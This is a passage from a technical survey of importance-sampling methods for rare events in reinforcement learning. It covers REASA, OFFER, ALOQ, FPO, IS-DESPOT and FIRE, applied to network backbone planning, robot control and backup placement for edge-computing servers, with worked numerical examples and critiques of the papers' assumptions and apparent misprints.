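2. Trigger a rare event with probability ε̂(s), let the simulator draw the next state from g or f accordingly, and observe the reward.
3. Compute the weight w for whichever kind of step occurred.
4. Compute the weighted temporal-difference error, w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s), and use it to update the current state and those visited shortly before.
5. After a rare event, move T(s) towards ε(s)(r + γV(s′)). After a normal step, move U(s) towards (1 − ε(s))(r + γV(s′)).
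6. Set ε̂(s) to |T(s)|/(|T(s)| + |U(s)|), but keep it between δ and 1 − δ.

Step 4 uses eligibility traces, which record how recently the simulation visited each state. At every step REASA multiplies the old traces by γλw, where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back an error reaches. In the one-step example, just one rare event and one normal step set T = 10 and U = 0.999, which raises the sampling rate to 0.909.

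The floor δ ensures that the data include both rare-event and normal steps and that the weights stay finite. Frank's thesis recommends setting δ to a tenth of the smallest rare-event probability. With ε = 0.001, that limits a rare event's weight to 10, but a normal step could still have a weight of nearly 10,000 if ε̂ reached its upper limit.

Adjusting only the overall rate of rare events usually can't eliminate the variance. Suppose the rare event in the example is a break in one of ten links, each equally likely to be the one that breaks. A break in one particular link gives a reward of 100,000, and breaks in the others have no effect. The average reward of a rare event is still 10,000, but the standard deviation of plain sampling is now about 1,000. REASA cuts it to about 31, and no other event rate does noticeably better, because nine out of ten simulated breaks still contribute nothing.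 ASA can reduce the standard deviation to zero by choosing which link breaks.

Later methods fall between these two. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the individual random choices of the environment, such as the moves of surrounding cars. The method needs the natural probabilities of these choices but not the function that turns them into a next state. In a small grid world where the agent fails about four times in a thousand, it converged in about 8,900 steps, while plain simulation took 78,300. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) learns a proposal distribution that depends on the state, and combines several proposals in case the system can fail in different ways.

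### What the proofs guarantee

Frank and colleagues prove that REASA's value estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, provided that the step sizes shrink suitably and the Markov chain does not split into separate parts that the simulation can never leave. The weighted target has the same average at every sampling rate, so changing ε̂ during learning changes the noise in the updates but not the values they approach. In the thesis version of the proof, Frank treats REASA without eligibility traces as a special case of ASA and then shows that adding traces preserves convergence.

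The thesis also proves that the return has zero variance under p* in problems with many steps. The variance of the return from a state equals the variance introduced by the next transition plus a weighted sum of the variances from the states that may follow. Under p*, the next transition introduces no variance in any state, so no variance accumulates over the steps.

These theorems don't establish how fast REASA converges. Raising the event rate leaves fewer normal steps in a simulation of fixed length, so the estimate of normal operation gets worse. Raising the rate helps only if rare events cause most of the error. Frank found that the sampling rate tended to approach its optimum quickly and then oscillate around it, but gave no general bound on the speed.

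### Random chains and a ten-city backbone

The first experiment used randomly generated Markov chains with ten regular states and one rare-event state. Each regular state led to the rare-event state with probability 0.001. That transition gave a reward of about 10,000, while other transitions gave about 1. The discount factor was 0.7. Frank and colleagues averaged 70 runs of 5,000 steps for REASA and ASA. For the baseline, ordinary temporal-difference learning, they ran 2,300 real steps for every plotted step, so that each plotted step had about a 90% chance of including a rare event.

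REASA and ASA produced almost the same curves, and both beat the baseline even though it used 2,300 times as many transitions. But Frank and colleagues kept all rewards positive so that ASA could run, so the rare events in this test brought large gains rather than losses. The method also works best when all rewards are positive. With only one rare-event state and similar rewards everywhere else, controlling the remaining transitions could improve the results only slightly, so the near-tie with ASA is weak evidence about systems with many kinds of failure.

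In the backbone experiment, each pair of cities initially needs between 3 and 60 gigabytes per second, and demand grows by about 3% a year. Building a link costs $500,000 a mile, and activating another 25 gigabytes per second of capacity costs $30,000 a mile. Each gigabyte per second of traffic earns $1,000 a day per mile if delivered and incurs a penalty of $200,000 an hour per mile if not, so a 12-hour outage costs 2,400 times what the lost traffic would have earned in a day. Each link fails with probability 1/1,460 a day, or about once in four years, and stays down for 12 hours on average.

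The policy under evaluation runs a tree of nine links for ten simulated years. It adds capacity when a link is 90% full but never builds a new link, so the network remains a tree and every failure disconnects part of it. There are too many states to store a value for each, so Frank and colleagues estimated the value as a weighted sum of 271 features, which record which links exist, which are down and how full they are. This version of REASA uses a single event rate for the whole network, where an event is a day on which at least one link fails.

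REASA's estimate settled within the first 2,000 simulated decades. The ordinary method's estimate was still fluctuating widely at that point, although it reached the same value in longer runs. A simulated decade includes about 22 failures, but at a discount factor of 0.95 per day, the value of a state depends mostly on the next 20 days or so, and only about one such period in nine includes a failure. Settling sooner matters because the simulator has to reroute all the traffic for each simulated day.

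After 10,000 simulated decades, REASA's event rate had settled at 0.155 a day. With nine links, that means each link fails about every 54 days, 27 times as often as in reality. The rate is well below the 0.909 in the one-step example because the normal contribution U includes the discounted value of all later days, when links can also fail.

The paper gives the natural event rate as 0.00896 a day, but its other figures imply about 0.0062, since nine links each fail once in 1,460 days. The printed rate would be right if each link failed once in 1,000 days. The text probably misreports one of the two rates. If the simulator had used one and the weights the other, REASA would have overstated the effect of failures by nearly half, and it would probably not have converged to the same value as the ordinary method, which uses no weights.

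Setting λ = 1 in this experiment also carries a risk, because the variance of the eligibility traces keeps growing over a long simulation. At the learned event rate, each normal day multiplies the old traces by about 1.11, and each day with a failure multiplies them by about 0.055. The average squared factor is about 1.05, which is above 1, so the variance grows. REASA converged anyway, with an initial step size of only about 0.00003. Setting λ to 0.9 would lower the average squared factor to 0.85 and stop the growth.

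### Is the failure probability known?

REASA takes the true failure probability as given, but published rates for fibre vary widely. *Optical Networks and Interconnects* (2023) gives a range of 0.1 to 2.1 failures per 1,000 km of link a year. *Transition-Aware Routing in Hybrid Hollow-Core/Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) cites a field statistic of 4.39 cable cuts per 1,000 miles a year, or about 2.7 per 1,000 km. A link that fails once in four years would be about 92 km long at that rate, and 2,500 km long at the lowest rate in the 2023 range.

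An error in this number biases the estimated value. If the rare loss of 10,000 has a probability of 0.002 instead of 0.001, the true value is about −19, but REASA still converges to −9. More simulation cannot reveal the error, because failures in the simulator happen at the sampling rate and the assumed probability enters only through the weights. For the same reason, the designer can record the simulated transitions and reweight them for other failure probabilities without running the simulator again. Because published failure rates vary widely, a range of values would reflect the uncertainty better than a single one.

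The simulator must also include the relevant failures, because REASA can learn from whatever g produces but doesn't search for dangerous conditions that nobody has listed. The planning simulator models only severed links. *A Social Network Under Social Distancing*, which describes Facebook's backbone, lists router misconfigurations and power outages alongside fibre cuts, and reports that such failures occur daily in a network of that size. Even with links as reliable as those in the planning task, a network of 1,000 links would have at least one failure on about half of all days. In such a network, "some link is down" is no longer a rare event, and making its rate adjustable would achieve little. The designer would have to single out the combinations of failures that cut off traffic.

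### When the planner can build new links

REASA assumes that the event probability does not depend on the controller's actions. This holds for the fixed tree, but not when the planner can add links, because each new link can also fail. The daily event rate is about 0.006 with nine links and would be about 0.03 with all 45 possible links between the ten cities.

In his thesis, Frank nevertheless tried REASA on the control task, combining it with SARSA, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and mostly picks the best one. On the ten-city network, the combination learned no faster than SARSA alone. Early in training the planner built far more links than it needed, and later it learned to manage with fewer. For most of training the network had spare routes, so a single failure lost no traffic. Link failures were still infrequent, but they were no longer rare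 significant events, so sampling more of them taught the planner nothing.

In the thesis, Frank also trained a planner on a 26-node network based on AT&T's backbone. After almost 30 days of computing per run, its design performed within about 10% of AT&T's actual design. Frank did not run plain SARSA on that network, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can design a fairly large network, but it doesn't show whether importance sampling helped. *FIRE* (2022) later used importance sampling to learn a policy for edge-computing servers that fail.

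Once a network has spare routes, the main concern is two links failing together. Suppose ten cities form a ring of ten links. After one break, traffic can go the other way round, but any two breaks split the ring. If links fail independently at the planning task's rate, two will fail on the same day about once in 130 years. Now suppose that two neighbouring links enter a city through the same duct, which makes up a quarter of each link's length. A cut there isolates the city, and if the risk is spread evenly along the fibre, it happens about once in 16 years. *ASCEND* (2026), a method for designing networks that withstand cuts, makes the probability of a cut proportional to fibre length and treats fibres that share a route as failing together.

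REASA can handle shared ducts if the simulator includes them, because they only affect g. But the simulator must raise the rate of failure events without changing what happens in each one. Making each link in the nine-link tree fail once in 54 days would break this condition, because about 7% of failure days would involve two or more links, compared with 0.3% at the natural rate. A weight with only two possible values cannot correct the difference, so the simulator would need a separate weight for each link.

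Failures can also cluster in time without being simultaneous. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) re-examined incidents from 2024 in which several undersea cables were damaged. It found no cables that failed within the same 60 seconds in the Red Sea, West African or Baltic incidents. The two Baltic breaks came about 18 hours apart. A simulator that draws each day's failures independently would almost never produce such a sequence. The version of REASA with one value per state could represent it by giving a higher failure probability to states in which a cable has just broken, but the version used for the backbone cannot, because its failure probability is the same in every state.

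## Control tasks in which the dangerous conditions are not known beforehand

REASA suits the backbone because the designer knows that cut fibres are the danger and can raise the rate of cuts directly. Someone who trains a helicopter controller in a simulator can adjust the wind and friction, but may not know which settings cause a crash. Wind and friction are environment variables, conditions that chance determines in reality but a designer can set in a simulator. In *OFFER*, Ciosek and Whiteson (2017) give the example of an engineer who may know that a tornado destabilises a helicopter, but not whether tornadoes affect the choice of policy, which settings produce one, or how often to simulate it.

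### OFFER's two updates

OFFER (off-environment reinforcement learning) is a policy-gradient method that learns a proposal distribution along with the policy. The designer supplies a proposal q with adjustable parameters ψ, such as the probability of a strong gust. OFFER then repeatedly simulates a run, updates the policy parameters θ and updates ψ.

Let g be the ordinary policy gradient from one run, and let w be the run's importance-sampling weight. The first update changes each policy parameter θᵢ:

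θᵢ ← θᵢ + α w gᵢ/hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the estimated size of the curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes with θᵢ. As in REASA, weighting keeps the average correct, so the choice of proposal affects only the noise in the weighted gradient wg.

The second update reduces that noise. OFFER minimises the variance of wg, summed over all the policy parameters. Since the average of wg is fixed, this amounts to minimising the average of w²|g|². The update, which OFFER smooths over past runs, is

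ψ ← ψ + β w²|g|² ∇log q(run; ψ)

This has the same form as a policy-gradient step, with w²|g|² in place of the return and β as the step size. Conditions that produced a large weighted gradient become more likely.

For a single event with true probability ε, the best simulated probability is

ψ* = εR/(εR + (1 − ε)N)

where R and N are the root-mean-square sizes of the gradient in runs with and without the event. If ε = 0.01 and R is 1,000 times N, then ψ* = 10/10.99, or about 0.91. The formula resembles REASA's, but it depends on how much an event contributes to the gradient rather than to the value.

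Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under certain conditions, and they remark that a poor proposal only slows learning. But one of those conditions is that the weighted gradients have bounded variance, and a sufficiently poor proposal violates it.

### Unequal gradient scales

Policy gradients scale with the rewards. If a designer multiplies all the rewards in a task by 1,000, the best policy stays the same but each update becomes 1,000 times larger, so the designer has to reduce the step size. Ciosek and Whiteson point out that rare events create this problem within a single task.

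Suppose one policy parameter matters only in normal runs, where its gradient is 2 and its curvature is 4. Another matters only in rare runs, where its gradient and curvature are both 1,000 times larger. With a common step size of 0.0001, the first parameter moves by 0.0002 and the second by 0.2. A larger step size would speed up learning for the first parameter but make the second overshoot.

Dividing by the curvature solves this. The ratio is 2/4 = 0.5 for the first parameter and 2,000/4,000 = 0.5 for the second, so they move at the same pace. In effect, each parameter gets its own learning rate. This is Newton's method applied to each parameter separately, and it takes about as much computation as ordinary gradient descent because it never inverts the full matrix of curvatures. It cannot separate the two kinds of run when they share a parameter, so the policy then has to be a compromise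 between them, and the larger penalties rightly count for more.

### Mountain car and a robot arm

In the mountain-car task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Ciosek and Whiteson added an event that occurs in 1% of episodes. It shifts the landscape to the right, which changes when the car should reverse direction, and multiplies all penalties by 1,000. If episodes would otherwise have the same total penalty, those with the event account for about 91% of the expected penalty. They compared OFFER with the same policy-gradient method without a learned proposal, averaging 48 runs of each.

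In one version, the policy had separate features for normal and rare episodes, so it could learn a different behaviour for each. The baseline improved in normal episodes, but its overall penalty hardly fell. OFFER raised the rare event's probability to about 0.8 and greatly reduced the overall penalty, although it learned more slowly in normal episodes.

In another version, the policy used the same features for both kinds of episode and could not distinguish between the two kinds. OFFER raised the event's probability to about 0.9, close to the 0.91 in the calculation above. It again did much better than the baseline overall, and it soon caught up in normal episodes because the two landscapes are similar enough for experience of one to help in the other.

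These two versions hardly test whether OFFER can discover a danger. In both, the only adjustable parameter was the probability of the rare event, so the designer had already identified the event, just as REASA requires. A third version had four adjustable probabilities. Two were for triggers that had to coincide for the rare event to occur, and the other two were for a slippery track and jittery controls, which had milder effects. OFFER made both triggers likely and outperformed the baseline. The probabilities of the two milder conditions varied from run to run.

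In the robot-arm task, a three-jointed arm receives a penalty that grows with the distance between its tip and a target. A wall is usually far away but occasionally close, and hitting it brings a large penalty. OFFER learned to avoid the wall, while the baseline failed to solve the task. Ciosek and Whiteson left the helicopter itself for future work.

### Weights over long runs

In mountain car, the simulator determines once per episode whether the rare event occurs, so an episode's weight does not depend on its length. If the event's true probability is 0.01 and its simulated probability is 0.8, a rare episode has weight 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125 and a normal one has weight 0.99/0.2 = 4.95. When conditions vary at every step, the weight is a product of many ratios, and the weights can degenerate, so that a few runs have almost all the total weight.

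Suppose a gust strikes with probability 0.01 at each step, and the proposal raises this to 0.1. A calm step then has weight 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, and a gust has weight 0.1. A typical run of 100 steps contains ten gusts and has a total weight of about 0.0000005, while a run with no gusts has a weight of about 14,000. Statisticians measure the effect of such uneven weights by the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. It equals the number of runs divided by the average squared weight, which here grows by a factor of 1.09 per step. For 1,000 runs, the effective sample size is about 420 after 10 steps and less than one after 100.

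OFFER's second update penalises large weights, so it would probably lower the gust probability, which would stabilise the updates but make gusts rare again. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2018), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, therefore describe OFFER as suitable only when the environment variable affects only the initial state.

*Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019) adds that OFFER needs a full transition model to compute its weights. If the proposal changes the friction under a robot's feet, the weight at each step is a ratio of the probabilities of the resulting movement with and without the change. A black-box simulator does not report these probabilities. The objection is weaker when the simulator draws the condition separately and records it. The unknown physics then cancels out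 of the ratio, as it does in REASA, leaving only the probabilities of the drawn conditions. The product of these ratios can still degenerate over a long run.

### ALOQ models the return

ALOQ (alternating optimisation and quadrature), which Paul and colleagues propose, uses no importance weights. It models the return of a run as a function of the policy's parameters and the environment's conditions. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function at untested points and attaches an uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested ones. ALOQ repeats these steps:

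1. For each candidate policy, average the predicted returns over the true distribution of conditions. This gives a predicted mean μ and an uncertainty σ.
2. Choose the policy with the highest μ + κσ, where κ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain policies.
3. Choose the conditions that would most reduce σ for that policy, and simulate the pair.
4. Simulate the policy that currently looks best, again under the most informative conditions.
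5. Update the model with both results.

ALOQ simulates rare conditions that strongly affect the average return far more often than they would occur by chance, because they are informative. It uses their true probabilities only when averaging the returns. Returns change much more abruptly near a collision than elsewhere, but the model treats them as similarly smooth everywhere. ALOQ compensates by stretching and compressing the scales of its inputs.

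Paul and colleagues tested ALOQ on a simulated arm that had to move its tip close to a target near a wall. The arm's position is uncertain, and the joint angles that reach the target exactly have a 12% chance of causing a collision. Over 20 runs, the median expected cost of the final policy was 8.9 for ALOQ. It was 16.4 when ALOQ drew conditions at random, 17.3 when it did not rescale inputs, and 28.3 for TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each policy change. TRPO settled on a policy with a fairly high risk of collision and did not recover within 10,000 simulator calls, although it could solve the task when there was no wall.

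In another test, Paul and colleagues did not give ALOQ the distribution of conditions. The joints had an unknown rigidity, and too much torque broke them. The researchers estimated the distribution from trials of a baseline policy, then ran ALOQ on the estimate. ALOQ's policy had costs of 70 or more in 0.2% of episodes, compared with 4.2% for a policy designed for the single most likely rigidity. Its average cost was 31% lower, although it did slightly worse in some ordinary cases.

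They also used ALOQ to choose a gait for a six-legged robot that might lose or damage any of four legs, and the chosen gait worked on a physical robot with damage limited to the rear legs. In simulation, each of those four legs had a 15% chance of damage, so any particular combination of damage was rare, but at least one leg was damaged in about 48% of trials.

ALOQ makes good use of each simulation but does not scale to large policies. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of simulations, so ten times as many simulations take about a thousand times as long. The Gaussian process it uses also works poorly with many inputs. In a later test on a one-dimensional task, a policy with only 47 parameters was too large for ALOQ to perform well.

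### Choosing conditions by the policy they produce

Fingerprint Policy Optimisation (FPO) combines a policy-gradient method, which can train large networks, with a Gaussian process that chooses only the training conditions. At each iteration, FPO searches for the distribution of conditions that will produce the best next policy. TRPO then updates the policy on runs from that distribution. Finally, FPO measures the new policy's expected return under the true distribution and adds the result to the Gaussian process.

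The model must account for the current policy, since the most useful training conditions change as the policy improves. A neural network has too many parameters for a Gaussian process, so FPO uses a fingerprint, a short summary of the policy's behaviour. One version records the mean and spread of the states the policy visits, and another does the same for its actions. Both also include the training iteration number.

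FPO does not reweight the gradients, so they are biased towards the conditions it has chosen. This bias can help. In the main experiment, a simulated two-legged runner called the half cheetah has a target speed of 2 in 98% of episodes. In the other 2%, the target is 4 and there is a large bonus. The policy cannot observe the target. Paul and colleagues ran each method ten times and obtained these median expected returns:

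| Method | Median return |
|---|---|
| FPO | 5,464 |
| Training on the extreme 20% of returns | 4,066 |
| Running every condition and weighting by true probability | 2,796 |
| Random training distribution | 2,133 |
| OFFER | 1,097 |
| Ordinary TRPO | 1,071 |

EPOpt, the method in the second row, needed about five times as many samples as FPO. It normally trains on the worst runs, but Paul and colleagues trained it on the best runs because the rare event here is a bonus.

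OFFER and ordinary TRPO learned to run at a speed of 2 and ignored the rare target. The method in the third row runs both targets every time, so its gradient has no noise from the random choice of target, yet it still falls far short of FPO. Reducing variance, OFFER's aim, is therefore not enough. A cheetah that already runs at 2 probably loses reward in most episodes if it speeds up slightly, so even an accurate gradient can keep it at that speed. FPO simulated the rare target in 50% to 60% of episodes, which pushed the policy towards higher speeds. Its success also depended on the rule for choosing conditions, as the median fell to 3,187 with a rule that explores more.

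Another experiment used a simulated four-legged ant that had a 5% chance of damage at speeds above 2. FPO achieved a median return of 674, compared with −1,669 for ordinary TRPO, under which the ant kept running too fast. FPO simulated damage about half the time. Training with any fixed damage probability from 0.3 to 0.7 eventually produced equally good policies, though learning was much slower at first. A rough guess at the sampling rate may be enough when the designer already knows which event matters.

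### Importance sampling during online planning

OFFER, ALOQ and FPO finish training before anyone uses the controller. An online planner instead simulates possible futures before each action. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2016) adds importance sampling to DESPOT, an online planner for robots that cannot fully observe their situation. The new version, IS-DESPOT, first learns from offline simulations which states have large or highly variable returns. It then samples these states more often while planning and reweights the results.

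In one test, an agent can open one of two doors or, for a penalty of 1, listen for a tiger with 85% accuracy. The tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability 0.01, and opening that door when it is there carries a penalty of 10,000. IS-DESPOT placed the tiger there in 60% of its scenarios. Its average reward was 3.7, compared with −2.2 for DESPOT. IS-DESPOT was close to optimal with just 32 scenarios, while DESPOT did not reach that level with 500. On a simulated minefield with about 10⁴⁹ possible states, IS-DESPOT stepped on fewer mines, which reduced the average loss from 11.1 to 3.5.

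Luo and colleagues also prove an error bound that shows how weights limit the depth of planning. The bound contains the largest possible weight, which is the largest one-step ratio raised to the power of the planning depth. If the largest ratio is 1.5, this weight is about 58 at a depth of 10 and about 3,300 at a depth of 20. The number of scenarios would have to grow in proportion to keep the bound fixed. This is a worst case, and the minefield results show that planning can still work well.

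### What the designer must know

All four methods need adjustable conditions and some knowledge of how likely those conditions are in reality. They differ in their other requirements and in how they scale.

| Method | Also requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OFFER | Probability ratios for each run | Weights degenerate if conditions change at every step |
| ALOQ | A policy with few parameters | Computing time grows with the cube of the number of simulations |
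| FPO | Measurement of each new policy under all conditions | Few adjustable conditions |
| IS-DESPOT | A probabilistic model and hand-chosen features | Planning depth and time per action |

If training starts from the true distribution, OFFER has to encounter an unknown danger by chance before it can raise that danger's probability in training. ALOQ actively tests conditions where its predictions are uncertain, but it assumes that results vary smoothly across conditions, so it may miss a danger confined to a narrow range of wind speeds. FPO checks every condition when there are only a few, and otherwise picks points for numerical integration, which becomes impractical with many environment variables. The main experiments used events with probabilities between 1% and 12%, so they offer little evidence about much rarer ones.

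### Learned training distributions since 2025

Recent methods can train much larger policies, and some no longer need a full transition model. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* selects scenarios from a finite list, such as 10,000 terrain cells for a simulated four-legged robot. The designer knows each scenario's true probability and its probability under the proposal distribution, so the importance weight does not depend on the robot's physics.

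The ideal proposal samples each scenario in proportion to its true probability times the size of its gradient, which extends OFFER's formula for one event to a whole list. The method replaces the gradient size with the output of a small network that predicts failures. This is an approximation, because some failures are unavoidable and a near miss may be more instructive than a failure. After 12 rounds of training on a simulated manipulation task with random pushes, the policy failed 2.34% of the time, compared with 3.36% for a policy trained on randomly chosen pushes.

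Large weights remain a problem. The same work tested policies in 50 trials on a physical robot arm. Each trial's weight was a single ratio, for the starting position of an object, yet the effective sample size was 12.4. For the four-legged robot, the weight is a product of ratios because the terrain varies from step to step. During training, the method normalises the weights and resamples the collected data, which restores the true frequencies only approximately.

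Concentrating on dangerous cases can also harm ordinary performance. In a small classification test, covering more kinds of exception raised accuracy on nine of them from 45.4% to 77.2% but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92.4% to 70.8%. The robots therefore keep their original policy and switch to the specially trained one when the predicted risk is high. Six rounds of training reduced the four-legged robot's failures from 3.58 to 2.43 per 10,000, and adjusting the switching threshold then reduced them to 1.47.

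Other methods drop the correction for altered frequencies, or optimise something other than expected return. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) uses a neural network to represent the distribution of simulator settings and adjusts it during training. The resulting policies worked over a wider range of settings than those from earlier methods, but training was occasionally unstable. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates risky driving scenarios and more often samples those that the current policy will probably fail. A safe manoeuvre can still resolve these scenarios, which avoids wasting training on crashes that no controller could prevent. Near misses are useful for the same reason. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that adding them to the training data improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at a test site.

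None of this guarantees the best average result under real conditions. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) warns that adversarial objectives can bias training towards the worst cases without showing which sequences of training distributions bring lasting improvement. It proposes optimising the training distribution itself, which is close to FPO's approach.

Yang and colleagues show that learned proposals can work over long sequences of decisions, but they use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, not to train a policy to avoid it. Importance weights also depend on the true distribution of conditions, which a simulator cannot supply. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) notes that when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot, nobody knows explicitly how often each state occurs in either setting.

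## Backup services for edge computing servers that fail

An operator can keep a second copy of a service elsewhere in case a server crashes, but the copy costs money even when nothing fails. *FIRE* trains a controller to decide when the copy is worth the cost. Marie Siew and colleagues first posted the work in 2022, and the final version appeared in 2025.

In edge computing, small servers at mobile base stations and Wi-Fi access points run applications for nearby users. Some applications, such as obstacle detection in a car, cannot tolerate the delay of communicating with a distant data centre. But edge servers usually lack a data centre's liquid cooling, fire-suppression gas and duplicated power lines, so they are more likely to fail.

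### The placement problem

As a user moves between access points, the service, a container or virtual machine that runs the user's application, has to follow. The state in each period consists of the user's location, the service's location, whether the service's server has failed, and whether a backup exists. The action sets the locations of the service and the backup for the next period, before the controller observes where the user goes. With nine access points, there are 90 possible actions, because the service has nine locations and the backup has ten options, the same nine locations or no backup.

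The controller minimises the expected discounted sum of four costs:

- Delay grows with the distance between the user and the service.
- Migration cost grows with the distance the service moves.
- Backup cost is a storage charge in each period, plus the cost of moving the backup.
- Failure cost is a fixed penalty when the service's server fails and no other server holds a backup.

Strictly, the state should also include the backup's location, because the cost of moving a backup depends on where it is.

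A server fails with probability ε whatever the controller does, but the controller's action still determines where the service and its backup are when the failure happens. Without that influence, a backup would be useless. In the backbone model, by contrast, the action did not affect the state that followed a rare event.

### When a backup pays

Suppose delay and migration cost 10 per period on average, a failure adds 500, and the failure probability is 0.01. A backup costs 2 per period and always works.

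| | Normal period | Period with a failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 10 | 510 | 15 |
| Backup | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The backup makes 99% of periods more expensive but lowers the average cost. In general, a backup with cost B per period pays if

B < ε(1 − f)F

where F is the extra cost of a failure and f is the chance that the backup fails too. In the example, the limit is 0.01 × 500 = 5. If a fifth of failures also take out the backup, perhaps because both servers share a power supply, the limit falls to 4.

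A learner can easily miss this because there is a 37% chance that no failure occurs in 100 periods, in which case the backup appears to have wasted 200.

Moving a backup also has a cost. In their main single-user experiment, Siew and colleagues used a failure probability of 0.01, a failure cost of 500 and delays between 2 and 10, and set the cost of a move roughly equal to the corresponding delay. If all the costs have equal weight, a backup saves an average of 5 per period (0.01 × 500). Moving it every period could easily cost more than that, so it should usually stay where it is.

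### Learning a policy with ImRE

ImRE, the basic algorithm in *FIRE*, adds importance sampling to Q-learning. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The reward is the negative of the cost. ImRE trains in a simulator by repeating these steps:

1. Trigger a server failure with the sampling probability ε̂(s), and draw the user's next location from probabilities based on historical data.
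2. Observe the reward r and compute the weight w, as in REASA.
3. Update the estimate for the action just taken: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[w(r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)) − Q(s, a)].
4. Reset ε̂(s) to the share of the state's value that comes from failures, again as in REASA.
5. Choose the next action, usually the one with the highest Q and occasionally a random one.

The trained policy then runs at the natural failure rate.

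REASA evaluates a fixed policy, so its best sampling rate stays fixed. ImRE takes the maximum over next actions in step 3, and its policy changes as the estimates improve, which also changes the best sampling rate.

In the example with γ = 0.9, never having a backup has a long-run cost of 15/(1 − 0.9) = 150. Failures contribute 0.01 × (510 + 0.9 × 150) = 6.45 of this, so the sampling rate is 6.45/150 = 0.043, about four times the natural rate. Once the policy always keeps a backup, a failure costs no more than a normal period, and the sampling rate returns to 0.01.

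That rate is ideal for evaluating the policy with a backup, but the learner also has to check whether it could do better without one, and no single sampling rate suits both actions. At a rate of 0.01, the target for keeping the backup has no noise, but the target for dropping it has a standard deviation of about 50. At 0.043, under the policy with no backup, the target for continuing without one has no noise, but the target for adding one has a standard deviation of about 24.

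Siew and colleagues nevertheless use one rate per state, because using one for each combination of state and action would require learning roughly 32,400 rates for nine access points. Frank had a related difficulty on the ten-city network, where link failures stopped mattering once the planner built spare routes.

### What the theorems prove

By the boundedness theorem, ImRE's estimates stay bounded with probability 1 if the discount factor is below 1 and the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do. The convergence theorem also requires, as REASA's does, that the system does not split into separate parts. The estimates then converge to the optimal Q-values for the true failure rate, and choosing the action with the highest value in each state gives an optimal policy.

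Because of the weights, the target in step 3 has the same average as in ordinary Q-learning:

HQ(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a)[r(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

If two sets of Q-values differ by at most 100, applying H leaves them at most 100γ apart. Applying H repeatedly therefore leads to the same Q-values from any starting point, and the shrinking step sizes average out the noise.

Ordinary Q-learning has the same guarantee. As with REASA, the theorem does not show that importance sampling speeds up learning. Convergence also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which is impractical in a large network.

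### Larger networks and tolerance for risk

*FIRE* includes three versions of the algorithm for problems too large for a table. ImFA represents Q as a weighted sum of features. ImDQL uses a neural network and computes its targets from a second copy of the network, which it updates only every K steps to keep training stable. As in ImRE, the weight w multiplies the target.

The third version, ImACRE, trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate the value of each state. Its printed update appears to misplace the weight w, using r + γV(s′) − wV(s) instead of w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s). With this error, the policy would learn as if servers failed at the simulated rate. At a simulated rate of 0.043, a backup would look worthwhile at any cost up to 21.5 per period, instead of 5. The code used in the experiments may apply the weight correctly.

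Another algorithm, RiTA, needs no retraining to serve users with different tolerances for failure. A user sets a risk tolerance ζ between 0 and 1. In each period, RiTA has probability ζ of following a policy trained without failures or backups. Otherwise, it follows the failure-aware policy.

RiTA can leave a tolerant user with a higher average cost and more risk than a permanent backup would. In the example, a user with ζ = 0.5 has a backup about half the time, which costs 13.5 per period on average and leaves the user exposed to a failure about once in 200 periods. Keeping the backup all the time costs 12 and removes the exposure. RiTA also cannot be more cautious than its failure-aware policy. If the backup cost 8 per period, a cautious user might still want it, but the failure-aware policy minimises expected cost and would go without it even at ζ = 0. Raising the failure cost would fix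 this but require training a new policy.

Siew and colleagues also derive a condition for when preparing for failures is worthwhile. At ζ = 0.5, the condition reduces to the rule B < ε(1 − f)F. At ζ = 1, however, it holds no matter how small the cost of a failure is, so the simple rule is a better guide.

### Costs in normal operation and under failure

Although Siew and colleagues call their experiments trace-driven, the delays come from ns-3, a network simulator, and the users' movements from a table of transition probabilities. They ran each method ten times and tested the trained policies at the true failure rate of 0.01 per period. They compared their algorithms with:

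- ordinary reinforcement learning that can place backups
- ordinary reinforcement learning that cannot place backups
- reinforcement learning in a simulator without failures or backups
- a greedy rule that puts the service and its backups at the user's most likely next locations.

With one user and nine access points, ImACRE had higher costs in normal periods than the other learned policies, but lower costs during failures and on average. Ordinary learning that could place backups avoided the high failure costs in some runs, but was much less consistent than ImACRE. The methods without backups had the highest failure costs.

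A second experiment had 13 users with separate services. Three of the nine servers took two periods to recover from a failure and the others took one. ImDQL's cost was again higher in normal periods but lower overall.

In a third experiment, 100 users in two cities shared two services, and a failure cost 1,000. Ordinary learning placed few or no backups. ImDQL had the lowest costs under failure, and its average costs were lower than the greedy rule's when users moved periodically between areas or stayed where they were. The greedy rule, which does not use importance sampling, also had lower average costs than ordinary learning, so much of the benefit seems to come from simply having backups. Importance sampling helps the learner discover that they are worth having.

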